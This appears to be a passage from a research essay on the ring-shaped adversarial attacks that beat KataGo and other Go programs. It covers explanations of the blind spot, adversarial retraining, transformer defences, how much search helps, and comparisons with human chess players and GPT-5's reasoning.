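Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both games, according to *Human games*. He knew how the attacks worked, so his wins don't show that an unprepared novice would avoid the trap. The cyclic adversary's results on a public Go server are more useful evidence. It played over 2,300 games there in a month and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Its search modeled human opponents as KataGo, which may have hurt it a little.

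Pelrine then learned the attack himself from the adversary's game records. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with that head start would almost never lose, whether to a person or a program.

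Pelrine's method has three stages. He first places a small group where the program is likely to surround it. He then surrounds the resulting ring, and finally secures the capture before the program reacts. He must also hold enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the game. In one game on the server, the ring was lost by move 189, but the program played nearly 50 more moves before resigning.

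Pelrine learned the attack as a strategy that worked from different starting positions and against programs he had never practised against. If KataGo failed only after certain exact sequences of moves, he would have had to memorise them and hope that the program made the expected replies. The weakness therefore fits the definition of a blind spot as a class of inputs. But a computer had to find the attack first. Go players had studied KataGo for years, and the team knew of nobody who had used rings to beat it consistently.

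### Counting the same liberties twice

The leading explanation comes from David Wu, the creator of KataGo, who posted it as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. He believes the network judges a group roughly by starting somewhere on it, following it in every direction and adding up the liberties and eyes. If the group branches like a tree, every path ends and the total is correct. A large ring has no end, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times.

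Suppose a ring of 20 black stones has six liberties and is racing a white group that has eight, so Black is losing. If the network counts liberties by moving one stone along the ring per layer, its count is six after 20 layers. By layer 40 it has gone around again and counted the same liberties twice, so its count is 12 and the ring seems to be winning. On a straight chain with six liberties, the count would have stopped at six. These numbers are invented, and a real network wouldn't count so neatly, but they show how a reasonable method could make a losing ring look safe.

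KataGo is a convolutional network. Each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so a step-by-step count would be natural for it to learn. Wu says the network handles small loops well, such as the stones around a single eye. He estimates that the faulty method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, partly because many large rings are safe anyway. Training therefore put little pressure on the network to learn a harder method that tracks which points have already been counted.

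If Wu is right, KataGo learned a general procedure rather than memorizing individual groups, as the compositional account predicts. But the procedure is wrong for one kind of input, and training didn't correct it because such inputs were rare, as the frequency account predicts.

### What changes when one stone breaks the ring

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself matters by editing positions so that the ring was complete in one version and broken in the other. They moved one stone by a single space, or swapped the colour of one stone or of two neighbouring ones. The edits left the best move, the liberties and the fate of every group unchanged, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

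Prediction 4 requires this kind of comparison, since the two positions should be about equally hard to calculate. The comparison resembles the control problem in the smothered-mate experiment. It also answers the possible objection that KataGo might misjudge the position because of the surrounded stones inside the ring or a complicated race, because both versions contain the same stones inside and the same race.

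The researchers then looked for the difference inside the network. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board when the ring was broken, while earlier layers had no comparable change. The same channels stood out in a hand-built position, in one from a real game and, more faintly, in one where the ring was safe. As a control, the researchers made an equally small edit to a position whose ring was already broken, and these channels showed no unusual change.

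Some of the same channels also differed between the original KataGo and a later version trained on ring positions. This is reasonable evidence that the channels are involved in how the network handles rings, but it doesn't show what they compute or that they cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues suspect that the problem may begin in earlier layers, since the two versions already differed noticeably around layers 21 and 22. The comparison also covered only a handful of positions.

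A stronger test would be to copy the activity of these channels from a broken ring into the matching complete one, as Jenner and colleagues did with single squares in chess. If KataGo then judged the complete ring correctly, the channels would clearly matter. To test Wu's explanation in particular, researchers could also vary the size of the ring while keeping its true number of liberties the same. If Wu is right, the size of the error should change regularly with the size of the ring, because a count that moves at a fixed speed goes round a small ring more often.

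### Objections to Wu's explanation

Wu's account is a hypothesis, and nobody has yet found the computation it describes in the network. Any explanation in which a closed loop matters would fit the edited positions equally well. For example, the network might treat the enclosed area as one large eye and overlook the stones inside.

A literal miscount of liberties is also a problematic explanation, because KataGo receives liberty counts as part of its input. Wu had earlier added code that calculates them to fix mistakes with very large groups, so the network shouldn't need to count a chain's current liberties. It must still judge how many liberties and eyes a group can get later, and whether loosely linked stones will stay connected, and it could double count when making those judgments. That version of the hypothesis is plausible but harder to test.

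A third question is whether convolution causes the weakness, as Wu's account suggests it might. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024; a different Wu) compared two networks with ten blocks of layers each. One was purely convolutional, and the other included three transformer blocks, which let every point on the board exchange information with every other point in one step. Both learned from a million games between strong human players. They then played 720 games against the cyclic adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring.

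| | Convolution only | With transformer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the adversary | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Error in judging who will own the ring's stones | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |

The error in the second row is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the true outcome, on a scale where −1 means White will own the stone and 1 means Black will. A network that always predicted 0, for "undecided", would have an error of 1. The convolutional network's error was much higher, so it was often confidently wrong. The mixed network did no better on average than always predicting 0, although it won most of its games.

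Better communication between distant parts of the board therefore seems to help, but the evidence doesn't show that the benefit is specific to rings. The mixed network also judged ladders better and was stronger in general, which may account for some of the extra wins. Convolution can't be the only cause, because Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a Go program without it also loses to ring attacks.

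Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions. But Ju and colleagues trained a convolutional network on human games, and it also misjudged rings badly. Large rings are rare in human games too, so their rarity in training explains both results more simply than self-play itself does.

### The same mistake in other programs

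Wang and colleagues also tested their adversary, without retraining it, on two other programs running at strengths that should be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few wins, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

These percentages are far too high for an ordinary weak player. By the Elo formula, a player who wins 6.1% of games is about 475 points below the opponent, and one who wins 3.5% is about 575 points below. A novice is probably at least 2,000 points below these programs and should win at most about one game in 100,000. The adversary's wins therefore suggest that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share KataGo's weakness.

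The low win rates don't mean that the other programs judge rings much better. The adversary plans its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, so a program that favors slightly different moves keeps disrupting the plan, perhaps without detecting any danger. A person can adapt to the program's replies. Pelrine beat Leela Zero running with 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary by the same team, also lists FineArt among the programs with a similar blind spot, and Tseng and colleagues add another Chinese program, Golaxy. Wu had seen ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero misjudge rings a couple of years before anyone built the adversary.

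Separately trained programs fail on the same unusual class of positions, which supports Prediction 7, but we can't tell from this which shared feature is responsible. The open-source programs use much the same combination of convolution, self-play and tree search, and the two Chinese programs probably do too, although their developers haven't published the code. All of the programs also play by the same rules, which make large rings rare.

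Programs that share a weakness can also differ in how easily an opponent exploits it. The final adversary always beats the latest KataGo network when that network plays without search, but it does much worse against a very early version of the program. In games from an earlier stage of the adversary's training, weaker play often helped that early version survive. When far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some happened to save its group. Pelrine compared this to human beginners, who also defend a lot because they can't tell when they need to.

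### How well template theory fits

At first sight, the ring attack is close to what prediction 4 describes. Solid lines of connected stones, a small dead group inside and plenty of territory nearby are all ordinary features, but the arrangement as a whole is rare. KataGo misjudges it badly and with high confidence, and changing one detail can correct its judgement.

However, the edited positions also count against the theory's explanation of the failure. A position with a broken ring is almost as strange as one with a complete ring, and the two differ by only one or two stones. A memory made of familiar groups would recognise nearly the same chunks in both, so it should misjudge both. But KataGo mainly misjudges the complete ring. Its error seems to depend on whether the stones form a closed loop, which is a property of the whole chain that no small chunk could capture. A large template could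 in principle include it, but players build templates from positions that come up often, and these positions are rare. Wu's explanation accounts for the difference much better.

A second difficulty is that template theory describes people, so if it explained KataGo's mistake, human experts might be expected to fall for rings too. Wang and colleagues say that a person would easily see the danger. They are probably right, but the claim rests mainly on the judgement of one strong player who already knew the trick. Nobody seems to have tested unprepared players on these positions under time pressure.

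Strong players can catch such a mistake because they know the rule for capture and can count the liberties of an odd-looking group one by one. Sheridan and Reingold's chess experts did something similar when they checked a tempting mate and rejected it if it was a blunder. Human Go players may therefore misjudge a ring at first glance and correct themselves a few seconds later, in which case template theory could still explain the first glance. Researchers could test this by showing Go players complete and broken rings for a second or two and asking which groups are alive.

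Wang and colleagues also built an unusual position by hand that tests a different skill. Black has several separate columns of stones and can capture a large white group by connecting them all. If White plays between two columns, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any other two. When KataGo played itself from this position, Black lost 40% of the time. Each step is simple, but a single mistake anywhere in the long sequence loses. These losses may be due to the length of the sequence rather than the unfamiliarity of the position, so they add little support for prediction 4.

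Finally, the theory didn't identify rings in advance. Someone who had applied it to Go in 2020 could have listed rare arrangements of common parts, but the list would have been very long, and nothing in the theory would have put rings near the top. Wu already knew rings were a problem from trying such positions on the networks.

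## Why training on the failures left new versions of them

Once the ring attack was public, KataGo's developers knew one kind of position that the program misjudged and could add examples of it to the training. Prediction 6 was that a network repaired this way would handle the failures it had trained on but still lose to new variants designed to beat it. Tseng and colleagues tested this with two kinds of extra training, and also tried replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a different design. They then trained new adversaries against each of the three defended programs.

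The table gives one result for each attack. All the adversaries used 600 visits per move. The last column compares the total computing used for the attacking network, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the total used for the defender.

| Defender | Attack | Attacker's wins | Defender's visits per move | Attack's cost as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones, no ring | 91% | 512 | 6% |
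| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring around one fixed shape | 65% | 4,096 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large, oblong ring | 75% | 4,096 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring from the ninth adversary | 59% | 4,096 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with loose links | 81% | 512 | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring after several passes | 91% | 512 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 78% | 65,536 | 467% |

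Every defended program lost most of its games to at least one new attack, and six of the seven attacks used a ring.

### Practice from ring positions

Since December 2022, some of KataGo's training games against itself have started from ring positions instead of an empty board. The share of these games grew from about 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more kinds of ring.

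The practice worked against the original adversary, which stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues resumed that adversary's training against a KataGo network from May 2023, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had received more than three times as much ring practice. Their new ring adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. They suspect that the practice had stopped every version of the attack except a narrow one.

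The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one in return. The adversary has arranged the board so that this capture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. Because KataGo can't make the capture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids, so missing information alone doesn't explain the mistake.

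In February 2024, David Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games, and the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won with a larger, oblong ring. They started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and used 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip), less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train KataGo.

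These weaknesses probably existed before the repairs. The large-ring adversary also beats earlier KataGo networks, and Wu found that older networks misjudge the gift positions too. The earlier training seems to have fixed KataGo's play in some ring positions but not in others.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues began with the KataGo network of June 2022 and the original adversary. In each round, KataGo first trained by playing 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo until it won most games or reached its computing limit.

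With at least 16 visits per move, each new defender usually beat the adversary it had practised against and all the earlier ones. It learned to do so quickly but rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though these adversaries play ordinary Go very badly. The training also modestly weakened normal play. At 4,096 visits, the final defender was about 107 Elo points below the network it started from.

The ninth adversary still won most of its games against the final defender. All nine adversaries used rings, but they varied the group inside. The second made the group very large, the seventh and eighth added ko fights (in which the players take turns capturing a single stone), and the ninth ended up with a small diamond. Tseng and colleagues think a person who could beat one of these attacks would almost certainly beat them all.

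A defender trained against a single line of adversaries might learn to counter only that line. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries that never played the defenders from earlier rounds. One started from a version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings, and it found a ring attack anyway. This attack leads KataGo to build a ring held together partly by pairs of stones with a gap between them. The shape is normally safe because either point in the gap connects the pair. When the adversary threatens one of these links, KataGo plays the connecting move and fills the ring's last liberty, though it could have captured one of several exposed stones instead. The other new adversary passes on its first few moves before building its ring. Both attacks largely fail when the defender searches more.

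In three of the nine rounds (five, six and eight), the adversary did poorly unless KataGo used very little search, so the next defender practised against a weak attack. More rounds with better adversaries might have produced a stronger defence, but Tseng and colleagues had used up their available computing resources.

### How local the repairs were

These results support prediction 6, because neither kind of extra training produced a network that withstood new variants. But the training also improved defence against some attacks it had not included. The final nine-round defender lost only 5% of its games to the ring adversary built for the December 2023 KataGo. Over the first four rounds, defenders had improved steadily against that adversary without training against it.

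The protection was uneven. The ninth adversary had never trained against the December 2023 KataGo, yet it won 36% of games against that network at 4,096 visits. A chunk memory that adds a test only where it went wrong would explain these gaps more easily than it would explain why the protection partly spread. Other theories would predict gaps too, because any system whose learning carries over only to fairly similar examples should leave some for an adversary to find.

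The repairs made the attack harder for people as well. Kellin Pelrine, who had copied the original ring attack with little trouble, needed more than 20 attempts to copy the narrow ring attack against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He found the large ring attack easier and won with it on his third attempt, against the same network at 4,096 visits.

The shares in the table make attacks look less demanding than they are, because most of the defender's computing went into learning Go, not into fixing its weaknesses. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Blocking a known attack therefore took much less computing than finding a new one. The attacker's advantage is that it needs to find only one gap, and that in these tests the defender had to stop learning before the last attack began.

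Tseng and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility of robust Go programs. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might be enough, if researchers can find attacks more efficiently. A defender could also keep learning while an opponent is trying to exploit it.

### A network without convolution

The third defence used a vision transformer to test whether convolution caused the failures, as Wu's double-counting explanation suggests. The transformer divides the board into small patches, and each patch can exchange information with every other in a single layer.

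Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer entirely on games it played against itself, without ring practice. With 65,536 visits per move, it was roughly as strong as the best human players. It beat one professional and split two games with another.

The transformer also had the ring weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. In a hand-built position on an 11 × 11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. A network with only 16 layers might struggle to work out a large ring on a full board, but that explanation is less convincing on a board this small.

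This is the only attack in the table that took more compute to train than its target. The transformer took 563 GPU-days to train, while the original adversary alone took 2,223. The new training alone took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's total. The result is therefore good evidence that the weakness exists in transformers, but not that exploiting it takes little compute.

The transformer has the weakness too, so it isn't limited to convolutional networks. Convolution could still make it worse, and Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer might not have it. They suspect self-play because it is the main thing their transformer still shares with the other programs, and playing an opponent that misjudges rings in the same way doesn't teach a program to judge them correctly. But they didn't test this by training a program another way, and the network trained on human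 games also had the weakness.

*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the more hopeful experiment described earlier. The original adversary's success rate was 70.44% against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against one mixed with transformer blocks. The mixed network did better from all 24 starting positions, although it still lost half its games from one of them. Both networks had learned from the same human games without ring practice, so the comparison suggests that architecture affects how often a program loses to a ring.

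The mixed network's result doesn't contradict Tseng and colleagues, because nobody trained a new adversary against that network. KataGo had stopped losing to the original adversary altogether, and newly trained adversaries still beat it.

How a network mixes convolutional and transformer blocks may also matter. On 9 × 9 boards, Wu and colleagues compared eleven arrangements of six blocks by playing them against small KataGo networks. The best mixture won 69.4% of its games, compared with 63.1% for the purely convolutional network and 46.4% for the pure transformer. A pure transformer may therefore be a poor test of what transformers can add to a Go program. The missing experiment is to train a strong mixed network through self-play and then train a new adversary against it.

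### What one explanation gives a novice

Tseng and colleagues say it is easy to tell novices how to defend against ring attacks. The defender should capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. This works against every ring variant they show, because the small group has few liberties and can't defend itself. Their claim about novices is plausible, but it is expert judgement that they didn't test.

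David Wu makes a similar comparison in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, but adds that loops can fool people too. Players learn a rule of thumb for spotting false eyes, which an opponent can eventually destroy. Roughly, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a looped shape called the two-headed dragon, both eyes look false by this rule, yet the group is alive. People often ask why the group isn't dead, but they usually understand after an explanation and a few examples. Wu thinks a network instead needs to see enough examples across many variations.

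If he is right, people and networks can start with much the same mistake and differ mainly in how they correct it. Chunking theory explains the mistake better than the correction. Chunks are tied to particular squares, so a player who had stored one ring would have no chunk for a larger ring elsewhere on the board. A template could cover more variation, but a novice probably has no templates.

The verbal rule is the more likely explanation. It covers any closed chain, and people can recognise a closed loop from experience outside Go. This is an inference, not a finding from an experiment on Go players.

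Researchers could test this explanation by teaching novices with the same ring positions. Some would hear the rule, and the others would see only how each position turned out. All of them would then face rings of new sizes with different groups inside. If the verbal rule matters, the novices who heard it should do much better on the new rings, and they may lose some of that advantage when they have only a second or two to look.

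The comparison with KataGo is also uneven because the novice has an easier task. By capturing the inside group early, the novice avoids having to work out who would win a long race to fill liberties. KataGo's value head has to predict the outcome for every position it evaluates. Wu lists complications such as shared liberties, eyes of different sizes, ko fights, and races between three or four groups. A novice who followed the advice could beat these adversaries and still misjudge many ring positions.

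Programmers can also give a program a rule directly, as Wang and colleagues did to stop the passing attack. A written rule can cover a whole class of mistakes, but someone must first identify the class and find a rule that fits it.

### KataGo in 2026

According to KataGo's May 2026 release notes, training was ongoing and the project was asking volunteers to donate computing time. That summer, the project released a transformer-based network. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the new network gives much stronger analysis at nearly the same speed and misreads complicated fights less often. AI Sensei sells Go analysis that uses KataGo, and its announcement includes no results for rings.

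Greater strength alone would not show that the weakness is gone. As Tseng and colleagues' transformer became stronger during training, it also became more vulnerable to the original adversary. The new KataGo network differs from theirs, so it needs to be tested separately with an adversary trained against it.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, thanks to the added examples. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because large rings can combine details in so many ways that the network will still misjudge some of them. He says nobody knows how to prevent this reliably.

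Wu had a similar experience with Go problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a collection from the early 1700s. It contains a huge group that the opponent could capture at once, but only by losing a larger fight. This is so rare in normal games that an ordinary Go program is, in Wu's words, "basically hopeless" at it. He trained a version of KataGo on games that all started from this position, and within a week it had found promising moves he had not seen in earlier analyses. Focused practice can evidently make a network very good at a position it used to misjudge, but this case doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to other positions.

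### Why Shin Jin-seo's win is different

Shin Jin-seo received a two-stone handicap in every game when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that his victory in the second game was the first official win by a professional over KataGo. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin had five hours plus 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while he was thinking.

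The handicap put Shin well ahead before he made a move, so he could win while playing worse than KataGo. 羊城晚报 puts that lead at about 17 points in the second game, which he won by 4.5. 观察者网 puts it at 18.5 in the third, which he won by 11.5. By these estimates, KataGo gained about 12.5 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third, but each game ended before it could catch up. One would expect such results when a stronger player gives a very good opponent a large head start.

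Shin's strategy also fits this explanation. In the second game, he chose a long opening sequence called the Flying Dagger, which fills much of the board early and leaves less room for a comeback. Early versions of KataGo misplayed that opening, but its developers had since added practice positions for it. In the third game, he mostly avoided fighting and protected his territory. Neither newspaper describes a ring or a sudden collapse by KataGo.

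Wins with a handicap could still reveal a blind spot if players kept winning through the same kind of position, especially if they were otherwise much too weak to win. The ring attack meets that standard even when the handicap favors KataGo, since Pelrine, an amateur, once gave it nine stones and still won.

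## What search and longer reasoning correct

KataGo lost to the ring attack even when it examined thousands of positions before each move. Prediction 5 was that search corrects such failures only partly, because learned patterns determine which positions the search examines and how it evaluates them. Chess players offer a rough comparison, since tournaments and experiments have varied their thinking time.

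### Chess players with less time

In blitz chess, each player has five minutes for the whole game, or about 7 seconds per move over 40 moves. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) reasoned that if fast recognition accounts for much of chess skill, blitz results should closely follow ordinary ratings. Three samples of blitz tournaments supported this. Blitz performance accounted for up to 81% of the variation in rating (a correlation of 0.9), although players had less than 5% of the usual time. Burns also expected speed to narrow the gap between players, but less among stronger ones, and the data supported that too.

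This is good evidence that quick processes matter a great deal, but it concerns how players rank against each other, not how good their moves are. If everyone's moves became equally worse in blitz, the correlation would stay the same. Strong players also search faster than weaker ones, so part of the 81% may reflect quick calculation.

*The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) examined a different kind of time pressure, using matches in which world champion Garry Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once. He had little time to look ahead on each board, but his results were only slightly below his usual level. After adding four more matches, Gobet put Kasparov's median performance at 2682 Elo, with the middle half of the results spread over about 200 points. That spread is about one standard deviation of chess skill, so the matches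 can't measure a small loss of strength precisely.

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) counted grandmasters' errors in rapid games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco and in classical games between the same players. A blunder was usually a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than a chess program's best choice. According to Gobet, players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, with about 3 minutes per move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds per move. At these rates, a player making 40 moves a game would blunder about once every five classical games and once every three or four rapid games. In blindfold games, where players couldn't see the position and played at about the rapid speed, the rate was 7.63, not reliably different from the rapid rate.

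Chabris and Hearst concluded that calculation matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. Gobet argued nearly the opposite, because thinking time fell more than sixfold while blunders rose by only 36.5%. Neither argument settles the question, because no theory had predicted how many extra blunders to expect. Gobet concedes that we can't tell whether the increase is large without knowing the blunder rates of weaker players. He also points out that a few players may have made most of the blunders.

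Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave chess players five minutes to think about each position and compared the first move they proposed with the one they finally chose. Stronger players proposed better first moves, and in complex positions players at every level tended to improve on theirs. The first proposal isn't pure recognition, though, because players usually look at the position for a while before they name a move. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) found that less skilled players were more vulnerable in tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure. This fits the idea that exact short-term calculation suffers most when time is short.

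Recognition therefore seems to set most of a player's level, while calculation removes some of the remaining errors. But time pressure doesn't separate the two cleanly, since a player who looks further ahead also recognises patterns in the imagined positions. Gobet's computer model SEARCH illustrates how closely they may be linked. When the model has 150,000 chunks, which is roughly grandmaster level, 62% of the moves it examines come from templates, 23% from single chunks, and 15% from general rules of thumb.

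These studies also mostly average over ordinary positions, where a player's first idea is usually sound. Extra time may help less when the first idea misleads. The candidate masters who missed the three-move mate had unlimited time, but they spent it looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar solution.

### Two errors in a small tree

Tree search can fail for a similar reason. Suppose a program must choose between a usual move and a rare one, and the rare one is correct. The program uses the search formula given earlier, with c = 1, and scores an untried move as an even game (0.5) plus its bonus. The numbers below are invented.

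| Source of the error | Policy probability, usual and rare move | Value estimate, usual and rare move | True value, usual and rare move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy head | 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.60 and 0.90 |
| Value head | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.99 and 0.98 | 0 and 1 |

In the first row, every walk takes the usual move until the bonus for the rare one is large enough to make up the difference. That takes about 12,000 walks. If the policy head had given the rare move a probability of 0.1, it would have taken 12. Once the program tries the rare move, the value head gives it a value of 0.90, and nearly all later walks go there. A bad policy estimate therefore delays the right answer, possibly beyond the time available, but enough search eventually corrects the error.

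In the second row, the program tries the rare move after only 40 walks, but the value head rates it slightly below the usual move, even though the usual move loses. More walks repeat the mistake unless one reaches a position that the network evaluates correctly, such as one where a large group has been captured. If each side has three plausible moves at every turn, there are 27 sequences of three moves but 6,561 sequences of eight. A more distant capture is generally much harder to find, even though a search doesn't try every sequence equally.

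Once a walk reaches the capture, the search can correct its evaluation quickly. At the opponent's turns it favours the opponent's best replies, so later walks follow the losing line and the average value of the usual move falls. But the policy head also guides which of the opponent's replies the search examines. If the policy head gives the decisive reply a very low probability, the search may take a long time to find even a short refutation.

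The chess network that preferred quiet moves to winning sacrifices mainly had the first problem, since its value head usually rated the sacrifice higher. KataGo's ring failures look more like the second, since its value head gives confident but wrong evaluations almost until the capture.

### How much search helps against each attack

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a program's results against an opponent improve as the program gets more computing time per move. The last column of the table gives this rate for six attacks, calculated from the win rates with the Elo formula. A larger number means that KataGo benefits more each time its search doubles.

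| Attack | Attacker's wins with less search | Attacker's wins with more search | KataGo's gain per doubling, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ring attack | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | about 40 |
| Large, oblong ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | about 40 |
| Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | about 30 |
| Ring around one fixed shape | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | about 70 |
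| Ring with loose links | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | about 270 |
| Ring after several passes | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | about 300 |

For comparison, Wang and colleagues estimate that an older KataGo network gains 834 Elo points in ordinary play when its search increases from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, or about 150 per doubling. Extra search helps less than half as much against the first four attacks and more than that baseline against the last two. Tseng and colleagues similarly find that KataGo needs more extra search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself whose search is fixed.

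The result at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so the original adversary's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads at once in those games, which tends to make each visit less useful. Still, the adversary won most of the games, even though 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Prediction 5 holds well for the first four attacks but not for the last two, which eight times as much search very nearly stops.

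### Why some traps survive a deeper search

The adversary's win rate could fall as KataGo searches more even if KataGo evaluates rings no more accurately. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies using KataGo's network without search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. When Wang and colleagues let an older version of the adversary simulate KataGo's full search, it won every game. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it searches more, even if it still underestimates their danger.

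To avoid these problems, the team's Go expert chose ten positions from games KataGo lost, each at its last chance to win. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits. The expert then gave it more search in the same positions.

| Visits | Winning move ranked first, out of 10 positions |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

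More search clearly improves KataGo's judgement here, although KataGo still made two mistakes with more than 300 times the original amount. These positions came from an older adversary that had trained against at most 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against up to 131,072 visits, and its traps were deeper. In 25 of its wins over KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins by the older adversary against less search. Every trap in the high-search games was at least five moves long, while six in the other games were only three moves long.

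The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. A search that large would normally resolve a fight of about eight moves, so the policy head was probably also steering the search away from the important lines. One of the three-move traps also suggests this, since KataGo found the right move there with 2.5 million visits but not with 1 million.

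The distance to the capture also helps explain why the loose-link attack fails when KataGo searches more. The adversary captures the ring on the move after KataGo's mistake, so even a fairly small search should reach that position. The early passing trick was just as short, and it stopped working once KataGo had at least 32 visits.

A deep trap's distance doesn't explain how an adversary learns it. Tseng and colleagues trained their large-ring adversary and their ninth adversary against opponents using roughly a thousand visits at most, yet both still won often against opponents using 65,536. The attacks that kept working against more search mostly started from an adversary that could already beat KataGo when KataGo searched deeply, while the loose-link adversary started from one that could not. But the adversary that passes on its first moves also had the stronger starting point, and it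 fails against more search. The researchers think chance and the total amount of training may matter too. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, so an attack that fails today might become much stronger with more training.

### GPT-5 with more reasoning

A language model that reasons before answering writes out intermediate steps, which can include possible moves and replies. The same network generates these moves, tracks the pieces and evaluates the resulting positions, so a mistake in any of these tasks can carry through to the answer.

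Pleiss and colleagues compared GPT-5 at minimal and moderate reasoning effort on their familiar, nearby and randomly arranged positions. Some losses in this table are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Positions | Average centipawn loss, minimal effort | Average centipawn loss, moderate effort | Reduction | Tokens per position, moderate effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 51 | 12 | 77% | 3,426 |
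| Nearby | 493 | 72 | 85% | 11,800 |
| Random placement | 846 | 299 | 65% | 16,953 |

More reasoning helped a great deal in all three conditions and made illegal moves much rarer. On random boards, at least 70% of GPT-5's moves were illegal at minimal effort. At moderate effort the share can't have been above 30%, because each illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000 centipawns and the average loss was 299.

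That average of 299 describes a typical move poorly because the losses varied so widely. To produce that spread, GPT-5 must have lost at least 500 centipawns, or played an illegal move, in about a quarter or more of the random positions, and it must have played quite well in many of the others.

In one position, more reasoning led GPT-5 to a legal move, but it still misjudged the position because it missed Black's reply. White was in check and had a pawn one step from promotion. At minimal effort, GPT-5 tried to move a knight, which left its king in check. At moderate effort, it responded to the check by capturing a piece on d6 with the knight. This was legal but lost 992 centipawns, because Black's queen could then give a check that stopped the pawn. Moving the king to b6 would have kept White well ahead.

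Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that the relative gap between familiar and random positions widened. Average loss on random boards was about 16 times the loss on familiar ones at minimal effort and about 25 times at moderate effort. Like the ratios discussed earlier, these depend heavily on the very small loss in familiar positions. The absolute gap shrank from 795 centipawns to 287, so reasoning brought GPT-5's play on random boards much closer to its play in familiar openings.

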